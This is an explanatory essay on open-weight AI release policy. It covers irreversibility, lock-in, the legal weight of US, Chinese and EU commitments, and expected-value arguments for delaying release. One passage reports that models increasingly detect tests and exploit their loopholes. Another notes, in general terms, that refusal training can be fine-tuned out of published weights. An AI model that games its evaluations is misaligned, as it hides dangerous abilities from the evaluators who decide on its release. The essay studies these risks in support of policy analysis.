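# Open-Weight AI Release Policy: Lock-in and the Cost of Reversal

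## Open-weight models and the commitments made to them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, has billions of weights, and the biggest now have trillions. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a market survey by the software analyst firm RedMonk, traces the practice of publishing weights back to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012.

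For years, open-weight models mostly interested researchers. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released a reasoning model good enough to alarm its American competitors. Within eighteen months, the American and Chinese governments had both put support for open models into national plans, and the European Union had begun to apply a law with special terms for them. By then, several smaller states were also building national systems on weights that foreign companies had published.

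People disagree about how far open-weight release policies can be reversed. Some want governments to wait before encouraging more releases, because nobody can take a release back. Others want their country to deliberately make openness permanent so that the rest of the world builds on its models. A third group thinks less is at stake, because governments and companies often change their minds about release. They disagree partly because they use "reversal" to mean different things, and partly because some mistake a favorable paragraph in a strategy document for a legal commitment.

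### What a download gives its owner

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights layer by layer, and produces a probability for each possible next word. The weights hold everything the model learned. Anyone who has the weights file and a fairly short program to do the multiplication has the model.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone, and can share copies. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, such as court records, to adapt its weights to a new task. They can also remove its refusals. Developers train models to refuse requests for things like malware, but that training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned, so fine-tuning can undo it. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem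 Strategy*, a think tank's submission on EU policy, thousands of models without their safeguards are already free to download from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing weights.

A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet and receive only the answers. The provider can watch for misuse, fix a fault for everyone overnight, raise the price, retire a version that customers liked, or close an account. Governments can act through the provider too. In 2026 the US government blocked access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a project with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that people abroad worried less about the model's dangerous abilities than about Washington holding a "kill switch". A downloaded copy can't be shut off this way, which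 appeals to foreign ministries but troubles people who study misuse.

Not everyone can run the largest open-weight models on their own hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), and RedMonk calls running it locally impractical. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to work at full capacity. Many users of the largest models therefore rent them from a cloud company, which feels day to day like using any other hosted service. But if one host raises its price or shuts down, another can offer the same weights.

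Open-weight is also a weaker term than open-source. Programmers call software open source when they can read its source code, change it and rebuild the program from it. People can change a model's weights without the training data, but they cannot recreate them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Politicians mostly ignore the distinction, so "open source" in an official text usually includes open weights and may mean much more.

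### Copies, practices and policies

A call to reverse open release can have any of three targets.

Once a model's weights are public, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback", according to the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of scientists, quoted by the Centre for Future Generations. Copies spread across mirror sites and peer-to-peer networks, and a developer who finds a flaw cannot make users install the fix.

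A developer's release practice, by contrast, can change with each model. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, published it nine months later, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. Of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking in 2026, it counted 51% as open in some form, so the market had no settled custom.

Government policy, meaning what a state permits, encourages or forbids, can change while existing copies and companies' habits stay the same. When OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights, every downloaded copy of GPT-2 kept working. If a government banned new releases, companies under its jurisdiction would have to stop, but laboratories elsewhere could continue.

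The costs fall on different people in each case. When a developer stops publishing, the firms that adapted its earlier models lose part of their investment. Their data keeps its value, but their tuned models age and the developer releases no successor. Eventually they have to choose another model, repeat the tuning and test every product again. A government that restricts release also has to pay for enforcement, which means checking what companies publish and, if it wants to eliminate existing copies, finding them. Experience with licences is discouraging. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but the Centre for Future Generations points to allegations that military users adopted them anyway.

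A state that invites others to build on its models and then withdraws the invitation suffers diplomatic damage. The episode over Fable gives some idea of that damage, though it involved a hosted model that nobody had promised to share.

The last cost is harm from the copies that remain. Victims of fraud or cyberattacks bear it, possibly years later and in another country. Strictly speaking, it is a cost of the original release, but it belongs in any calculation about reversal because reversing the policy does not remove those copies, however much a government spends on stopping the next model.

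### Lock-in, by way of a cordless drill

A household buys a cordless drill because it is on sale. The battery fits only that manufacturer's tools, so the household later buys a sander and a hedge trimmer from the same manufacturer. Ten years later, it has six tools, four batteries and two chargers.

In economics, path dependence means that earlier choices change how difficult or likely later choices are, so the order of events affects the outcome. A different sale in the first week would have led the household to fill its garage with another brand. The battery's installed base is the set of tools that depend on it, which the manufacturer would count across every such garage in the country. The switching cost is whatever the household must spend or lose to change brands. Each new tool also makes the batteries more useful, which is a small case of increasing returns, where an option becomes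 more attractive as more people (or here, tools) adopt it. Lock-in means keeping something one would not choose afresh. The household would be locked in if a rival's tools became plainly better and it kept its current brand only because replacing everything would cost too much.

Lock-in makes switching harder but still possible. The household can change brands if the rival's tools get good enough, or replace its tools one at a time as they break. People arguing about open models often overlook this and treat lock-in as permanent.

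People commit to an AI model when they build tuned versions of it, test suites for it, instructions suited to its quirks, and software to serve it. Open-weight models already have a large installed base. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, and they probably switch models more readily than most.

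Whole countries can be in the household's position, even when they download the model for free. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), a paper addressed to middle-sized powers, distinguishes two ways this happens. In vertical lock-in, a country adopts an open model together with the cloud service and chips it runs best on. Huawei, for instance, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud offering in South Africa. In horizontal lock-in, firms and ministries build applications on one family of models and its technical conventions, and come to depend on them.

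Users can also become a political force. Political scientists call it policy feedback when a policy creates groups that later defend or oppose it. In July 2026, for example, American officials suggested banning US companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies soon signed a letter against restrictions on open models.

### The American plan

The American commitment is one section of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text. The plan's reasons are mostly practical. Startups can use open models without depending on a supplier, businesses and public bodies can keep sensitive data in-house, and academics can run experiments that require the weights. The strategic reason is that open models might become global standards in some areas of business and research,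 and the White House wants the leading ones to be based on American values.

The most important clause legally is the White House's statement that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". The government's role is to create a supportive environment, and the section recommends five actions for doing so. Agencies should help develop a financial market for computing power, with spot and forward contracts like those for commodities, so that startups need not sign long leases with large cloud providers. They should widen researchers' access to private computing and models through a pilot called the National AI Research Resource, make that pilot a lasting operation, and publish a new research strategy. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration should convene people to promote the use of open models among small and medium-sized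 businesses.

None of this obliges a company to release anything or stops an agency from restricting a release. The AGORA editors classify the Plan as applying mainly to the government. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) counted over 90 recommendations in the Plan and noted that the administration issued three executive orders alongside it. An executive order is a president's formal instruction to federal agencies, and it binds them until a president revokes it. The orders covered "woke AI" and other subjects, but none was devoted to open weights, which have only a section in the Plan.

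So there is nothing to repeal, and a president can publish a different plan or agencies can let this one lapse. Even an executive order would give little protection. Near the start of the Plan, the White House lists among its achievements rescinding President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, which had lasted about fifteen months. The Tony Blair Institute describes the Plan as a pivot from an earlier American approach that favoured closed models.

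Dropping the encouragement, however, would not restrict anybody. A ban on publishing weights would need its own legal authority, either from Congress or from agencies' existing powers, and would have to hold up in court. Washington could therefore end its support for openness with almost no difficulty, but banning open release would be much harder.

### China's language on open source

China's official support for open-source AI predates large language models. In July 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued an AI development plan with four basic principles, including "Open-Source and Open". As translated in *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’ (2017)* by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), that principle covers sharing among industry, universities and research institutes, and the exchange of results between civilian and military users. It does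 not mention weights. Webster (2026) observes that the drafters could not have foreseen large language models, and that officials have since stretched the phrase to include open weights. China Justice Observer's legal database entry, *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), classifies the document as government policy, valid nationwide. The State Council could replace it with another document of the same kind.

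The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, has a more elaborate legal setting but little content on open source. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the chapter on digital technology has a sentence about strengthening the open-source ecosystem and the mechanisms that support it. A box on the "AI+" initiative, the campaign to use AI across the economy, includes a line under international cooperation about speeding up global open-source technology systems and communities. Neither passage mentions model weights or sets a target.

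The closing chapter of China's 15th Five-Year Plan separates binding tasks from indicative ones. Officials must assign responsibility for the binding tasks, which concern public services, the environment and security. For indicative tasks in industrial development, the state undertakes to create favourable conditions. Support for open source is most likely indicative. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes five-year plans in general as high-level guidance that leaves Beijing flexible about how to reach its priorities.

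Formally changing the plan is still laborious. The State Council proposes an adjustment, the Communist Party's Central Committee approves it, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress examines it and votes. A statute, the National Development Planning Law, has backed this procedure since 12 March 2026. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) reports that the legislature adopted the law on the day it approved the plan. China Policy's *how consequential is China's new Planning Law?*, a commentary, explains that the law is meant to stop local governments and ministries from altering plans at their own discretion.

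Beijing can restrict releases without changing the plan, so the plan does not show that China has entrenched open release more firmly than anyone else. In the same DigiChina forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa points out that the plan does not stop laboratories such as Alibaba's from moving in a closed direction. Webster is confident that the government could halt the publication of weights "through legal or other means". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, also in the forum, notes that the plan endorses "trigger-based regulation" for emerging industries, in which the state lets a technology run and steps in fast when a concrete danger appears. She thinks officials have taken a similar stance toward generative AI, and she warns that the method can produce sharp swings. Companies that rely on Chinese openness might want to give that part of the plan at least as much attention as the part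 on open source.

President Xi Jinping gave the most prominent endorsement on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He made four observations in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), the first of which was that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The second called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, and he returned to the danger of losing that control near the end of the speech. Webster takes the speech as evidence that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two aims, and cites a Chinese regulation on generative AI that commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security. Unlike the regulation, the speech is not law, and another speech could supersede it.

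A speech by Xi can still influence companies. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the conference, reported in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that companies study such statements for guidance they may profit from following. The forum's contributors did not, however, take the speech as a guarantee. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concluded that Beijing was not yet ready to give up open source, but she also predicted more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

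### The European exemption

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state and companies can rely on it in court. Its treatment of open models is the firmest legal commitment of the group and the narrowest.

The Act puts four main duties on a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe. The company must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to the businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts providers from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. The licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The copyright and training-data duties still apply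 to these providers.

A developer that charges money can lose the exemption. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a summary of the Commission's 2025 guidance, lists the absence of monetisation among the conditions. Under a recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, putting a component in an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation. Some of the best-known "open" models may fail to qualify because of their licences alone. Alibaba published its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model in 2026 on terms that restrict commercial use, which are hard to reconcile with a requirement that anyone may use and distribute the model.

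The more important limit is that the exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must then test the model against attack, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms for open-source models. Some of these duties are awkward for a provider that has published its weights, since it cannot see what others do with their copies. The threshold also limits the exemption to smaller models, excluding the powerful ones that a government would most likely want to restrict.

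According to EUbusiness, these duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. To remove the exemption, the Commission would have to propose an amending law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to pass it, a slow process that could be blocked at many points. But the Commission can shrink the exemption faster. Under the Act, it can change the computing threshold by a delegated act, a secondary measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the governments object. It can also revise its non-binding guidelines on its own. Even if the Commission does nothing, more models will cross a fixed threshold as developers use more computing power.

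None of this amounts to a right to publish weights. The exemption spares a qualifying provider some paperwork.

### National models that rest on open weights

According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national language model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The Swiss therefore don't depend on a foreign company to keep that model available. The consortium could keep its next model closed, but it could not withdraw Apertus, because it has already published the model under an open licence.

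Ukraine took the cheaper course of adapting an existing model. Its acting minister of digital transformation, Oleksandr Bornyakov, wrote in a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's paper that the country was fine-tuning Gemma, Google's open-weight model, to make its national model. Singapore's national programme similarly builds on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Bornyakov presented Gemma as the government's choice and said a national AI strategy was still on its way, so a later minister could presumably choose a different model without a parliamentary vote.

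The Ukrainian and Singaporean governments hold copies of open-weight models that Google and Alibaba cannot switch off. But they have no claim on the next version, so they depend on the developers continuing to release weights, which neither government controls.

### Whom the commitments bind

| Commitment | Legal form | Whom it binds | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, open-weight section (2025) | Plan with recommendations to agencies | No developer; agencies only as guidance | A new plan, or neglect |
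| China's AI plan (2017) | State Council policy | Officials, as guidance | A new State Council document |
| China's five-year plan (2026) | Plan approved by the legislature under a planning statute | State bodies; the open-source lines are probably indicative | State Council proposal, Central Committee approval, Standing Committee vote |
| Xi's speech (2026) | Speech | Nobody in law | Another speech |
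| EU AI Act, Article 53(2) | Regulation | The Commission and other authorities | An amending law; a lower threshold would narrow it |
| Ukraine's use of Gemma | Government choice | Nobody beyond the government itself | A new government decision |
| Switzerland's Apertus | Publication under a licence | The publishers, for that version | Nothing for existing copies; a decision by the institutions for later models |

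Of the governments' commitments, developers can enforce only the European exemption, which frees them from two duties. The rest are statements of intent, however formally they were adopted.

Private licences are more binding. The Apache licence, which Alibaba chose for a smaller Qwen model in 2026, grants its permissions irrevocably to everyone who follows its terms. A company that regrets an Apache release can stop offering the download, but users who already have the file may go on using, changing and sharing it. Open-source licences rest on copyright, and RedMonk notes that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, users would not have needed the developer's permissions and could still keep their copies, while the developer's prohibitions would lose much of their force.

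A licence covers only the version it comes with. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under fairly generous terms and K3 under stricter ones, and people who had built on K2 had no legal ground to object.

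## The case for waiting because release cannot be undone

Nobody can take Kimi K2 back from the people who downloaded it, including businesses that built on it and any fraudsters. People who want governments and developers to wait are mainly concerned about misuse. They argue that a developer who holds back a safe model for six months loses that time but can still publish, whereas a dangerous model stays in circulation once it is published, even if the developer improves the next one. They conclude that permission to publish the weights of highly capable models should come late, after testing, and in stages.

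### Who wants to wait, and for how long

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks.) They conceded that open release had so far done more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 probably did not pose the worst dangers. They worried about models likely to appear soon, which might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They wrote that there would be "no 'undo' function" if such a model did harm after release.

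Publishing open-source software tends to help defenders more than attackers, but the same might not be true of releasing a capable model's weights. Attackers can strip out the safeguards and train in new abilities, while researchers need a lot of time and money to find a flaw and may have no simple fix for it. Good behaviour in the developer's own tests is also weak evidence of safety, since a stranger can fine-tune the model into something the developer never tested.

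Seger and colleagues concluded that some models will be too risky to open "at least initially". They expected some of these to become safe to publish later, as safety methods and society's defences improved. In the meantime, developers could release a model to gradually larger groups, or give researchers and auditors special access. They did not expect every developer to do this voluntarily, so they wanted governments ready to use liability law, licensing and fines.

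Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) proposed tiers of access in *Beyond the Binary*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations. They argued that because open weights come with "no undo button", a developer should make a model as open as it can show to be safe. Most models would remain free to download. A frontier model that crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people could use it in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no tier was safe, the developer would not release the model.

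*International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the premise that release cannot be undone more than it supports a policy of waiting. In the key findings, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that "Open-weight model releases are irreversible." They make no specific policy recommendations and describe staged release as one option among several, but they do say that developers should not publish models without evaluating the risks, including what happens after someone removes the protections.

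Some companies agree, though their motives differ. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". He opposed a ban on open models but asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), closed laboratories stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies benefit from safety rules that keep competitors out.

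That suspicion is harder to direct at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Z.AI staff wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. It recommends treating pre-release test results as warning signs at a lower level of capability for open models than for closed ones, a rule that would apply to Z.AI's own models.

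### The value of an undecided question

The general argument for waiting comes from economics. In "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Building on it destroys the wilderness for good, but a planner who preserves it can still build next year. If the planner will know more by then about what the land is worth, preserving it has an extra value, because the planner can still act on that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. It exists even for a planner who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result.

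Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, in "Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty", and called it the irreversibility effect. Planners often simplify a problem by replacing each uncertain quantity with its average. Henry showed that this leads them to choose the irreversible option too often, because the averages leave out the chance to learn and change course.

Both results hold only if new information arrives while the decision is still open. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why that is hard to arrange. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Lead in petrol was one of Collingridge's cases.

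Collingridge's dilemma is worse for model weights than it was for leaded petrol. Governments eventually removed the lead, at some expense, but no amount of money could recover every copy of a released model. The dilemma is also an argument against simply delaying release, because if a model's dangers show up only in use, nobody will learn about them while it is locked away. Staged release is meant to avoid this problem by letting a growing number of people use the model while the developer can still withdraw it.

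Seger and colleagues want developers to wait for evidence before publishing model weights, while opponents of restriction want governments to wait for it before regulating. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

### One release in numbers

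Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit of 30 units. There is a 0.2 probability that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it also causes a loss of 100. The developer can publish now or wait until tests reveal whether the model is dangerous. Waiting reduces the benefit by 6 because people get the model later, so a safe model published after the wait brings 24.

Publishing now is worth 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10 on average, and never publishing is worth nothing, so a developer who considered only those two choices would publish. Waiting is worth more than either. There is an 80% chance that the model turns out to be safe, in which case the developer publishes it and gets 24. Otherwise the developer keeps it closed and gets nothing, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 24 = 19.2 on average.

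Now suppose that three quarters of the harm would occur anyway, because criminals would use some other model. The loss caused by this release falls to 25, and publishing now is worth 30 − 0.2 × 25 = 25. Waiting is still worth 19.2, so the developer should publish now.

The two choices are equally good when the attributable loss is 54. In general, if B is the benefit, c the value lost by waiting and p the probability of danger, waiting is better when the attributable loss exceeds B + c(1 − p)/p, which here is 30 + 6 × 4. The attributable loss has to exceed the benefit of 30, or the developer would want to publish even a dangerous model. It has to exceed it by more than four times the value lost by waiting, because a policy of waiting delays four safe models for every dangerous one it stops.

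Much of the argument about permanence is about how much of the harm would happen even without the release. Two people can agree that release is permanent, that the chance of danger is one in five and that the total harm would be 100, and still give opposite advice. If one thinks a third of the harm would happen anyway, the loss attributable to release is about 67, and they would advise the developer to wait. If the other thinks two thirds would, the loss is about 33, and they would advise the developer to publish.

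The probability that a model is dangerous matters too. If only one model in twenty were dangerous, the break-even loss would rise to 144, and waiting would be a mistake even if none of the harm would happen without the release. Seger and colleagues therefore have good reason to confine their case to highly capable models and extreme harms. Applying a policy of waiting to every small model on Hugging Face would mostly delay harmless releases.

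Permanence still makes a difference. Suppose the developer offered the same model as a hosted service and, if it proved dangerous, shut it off after a tenth of the damage. Launching the service at once would be worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22, even if the dangerous version did no good before the shutdown. That is more than waiting is worth, so the developer should launch the service now and publish the weights later.

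### Whether waiting reveals the danger

The example assumes that tests are always accurate. If the developer waits, learns nothing, and publishes anyway, the result is 24 − 20 = 4, which is less than the 10 from publishing at once. If a test catches half of the dangerous models and never flags a safe one, waiting is worth 11.6, only slightly more than publishing at once. If the test catches fewer than about two in five dangerous models, publishing at once is better.

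OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best-known case of a developer using a delay to learn. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recounts that OpenAI postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing. The company fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. OpenAI's researchers explained in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that they gave extra weight to how much the model added to existing dangers because they could do so little after release.

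Tests of this kind are becoming harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. They add that researchers still struggle to measure how well a model's safeguards would withstand real attackers. A laboratory also cannot easily anticipate every place an open model may end up, whether a hospital, a bank or a hobbyist's computer. These are good reasons to release a model in stages rather than after a single long delay, because each stage adds some experience of real use.

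Waiting also gives other people time to prepare, a benefit the worked example leaves out. Closed models have so far reached dangerous skill levels first, and defenders can use them to find and fix weaknesses before an open model catches up. The British government's AI Security Institute measured this interval for computer hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

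In 2025 the same institute had measured gaps of six to ten months, so defenders' time appears to be shrinking. A few months may be enough to repair a lot of software. But the institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results are better evidence of the models' relative skill than of how much damage they would do.

Biology is probably a worse case. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences such as vaccines would take years to develop and distribute even if all went well. If he is right, a six-month delay would do little for biosecurity, and a developer would have to withhold such a model for years or remove the dangerous knowledge before release. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering harmful material out of the training data can make a model ten times more resistant to malicious fine-tuning than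 defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

### The permanent costs of delay

Critics of waiting argue that a mistaken delay cannot always be undone. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, warns that if open models always trail closed ones, businesses and public agencies that need the best models will build on a handful of companies' services, which they cannot inspect or adapt. The commentary calls the result "digital feudalism". By the time an open model clears its safety tests, these users may have built so much on closed services that they no longer want to switch.

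On this view, delay destroys well over 6 of the 30 in benefit. In the worked example, waiting stops being the better choice once delay destroys 17.5, a little over half of the benefit. It is hard to say whether real delays destroy that much. A delay of a few months probably does not, since users change models often enough that a model released late can still attract them. A rule that keeps every open model a year or two behind for a decade could well do so.

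Waiting would also harm some research. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that certain kinds of safety research require the weights, and that scientists who rely on a hosted model cannot repeat an old experiment after the provider retires it. Releasing the weights later lets this research start, but too late to catch flaws that outsiders would otherwise have found in time.

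Restrictions imposed "at least initially" could also last indefinitely. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues ask whether some future models will be too capable for any tier to be safe, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They accept that this might be the safest course.

The drawbacks of waiting weaken the asymmetry between waiting and release but do not remove it. A government that discovers it has waited too long can permit publication, pay for an open model or break up a dominant company. These remedies are slow and might not work, but officials could at least try them. Once a dangerous model is in circulation, they can only limit the damage. The case for waiting is therefore strong for holding back one unusually capable model for some months, and weaker for a standing policy that keeps open models behind for years.

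The commentary in AI Frontiers concedes that developers may be unable to withdraw an open model, and would accept compulsory outside testing before release if necessary. Amodei also wants testing, as do Özcan and colleagues. When the results are unclear, the commentary would permit release, because it would block a model only on confident evidence of unacceptable risk. Özcan and colleagues would withhold the model until there is credible evidence that its developer can control the risk. Tests often give unclear results, so the choice between these standards decides a large share of cases.

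The commentary's evidence is out of date. It stated in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the AI Security Institute had ever observed. The institute would not predict whether open models will show similar jumps.

### When someone else publishes anyway

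A developer can learn a great deal by waiting but still prevent very little if others release similar models. According to Özcan and colleagues' article, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* gives an earlier example. Anthropic judged that its Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and kept it closed. By July 2025, a free-to-download update of DeepSeek's R1 was outscoring Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but the comparison shows how little one company can guarantee by keeping its own model closed.

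Delay matters most when the developer that waits is well ahead of everyone else. Holding back a model prevents misuse only until a comparable open model is released. If that release is three weeks away rather than a year, the delay prevents only three weeks of misuse, and users move to the competitor. Amodei concludes that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, and that China's government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too.

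### The marginal-risk reply

Kapoor and colleagues give the most careful reply on this point. They agree that release is irreversible, but they object that people who warn about a model often describe everything a criminal could do with it and leave out what the criminal could do already. They ask instead for the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that from closed models, web search and other existing tools.

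Kapoor and colleagues use a six-step method to assess whether open models increase a risk. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models make things worse, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found six of them incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, but did not call them wrong.

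The method doesn't always favour release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to software that searches for security flaws, they found little added risk, since attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They found considerable added risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let an amateur with a laptop make pictures of a particular person and plausible defences looked difficult. The finding on security flaws dates from early 2024 and assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, so someone should redo that analysis after the jumps of April 2026.

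People can read the same gpt-oss test results very differently. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that, on questions about practical laboratory know-how relevant to biological weapons, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so by the marginal standard, publishing gpt-oss changed little. But the best models in the comparison were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which is alarming regardless of how many models score that high.

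The usual answer to Kapoor and colleagues is that the baseline moves. Each release adds to what criminals already have, which makes the next one look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, compares this to slowly boiling a frog. If each of ten releases is only 5% more dangerous than the one before, the tenth is 63% more dangerous than the starting point, even though no one approved a large increase at any stage. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to base an open release decision on how the model's marginal risk compares with that of the previous open release. A provider can quickly withdraw a closed model that turns out to be too dangerous, but each open release stays in the baseline permanently.

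The harm that would happen anyway also depends partly on other developers' decisions. Imagine four developers with similar models, which together would do 100 units of harm if they proved dangerous. Each assumes that the other three will cause three quarters of the harm whatever it does, so it counts only 25 against its own release and publishes. Each is right about its own share, but the public faces the full 100. If a government or an agreement could bind all four, they would have to count the full 100 and should wait.

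The marginal-risk reply must also apply to benefits. If a rival's model would supply three quarters of the harm, it would probably supply much of the good as well. If it supplies three quarters of both, this release adds a benefit of 7.5, and waiting reduces that benefit by 1.5. Publishing now is then worth 7.5 − 0.2 × 25 = 2.5 and waiting is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so the developer should wait after all. To justify publishing at once, the developer needs some benefit that a rival's release would not provide, such as having the rest of the world build on its own model.

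## The case for making openness the standard others build on

Some supporters of open release think its largest benefit goes to the country whose models everyone else builds on. Once foreign companies and ministries have adapted those models and trained staff to use them, they will probably choose the next version too. The country gains customers, influence and a say in technical standards. On this view, lock-in is the goal, and a government should commit to openness early and in a way outsiders can rely on.

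### What the winning country would gain

The technology companies and other organisations that opposed restrictions in July 2026 made a commercial version of this argument in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter on Microsoft's website. They compare open models with the open-source software of the 1980s, which became the basis of most of the internet. They say American leadership in AI depends more on open models spreading through the country's factories, hospitals and farms than on a single outstanding model. They ask the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" that would push innovation overseas.

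Many of the signatories would profit from this. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open models that other companies trained. OpenAI and Google signed too, although both keep their best models closed.

*America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, an August 2026 commentary in Just Security, makes a foreign policy case for openness. Most governments, universities and startups will never be able to train a leading model. They will adapt someone else's open model to their own language and laws and connect it to their public services. The country that supplies that model will collect the commercial returns and have lasting influence over security and technical standards. If Washington shut down American open releases, these users would turn to Chinese models, and China would be no further behind.

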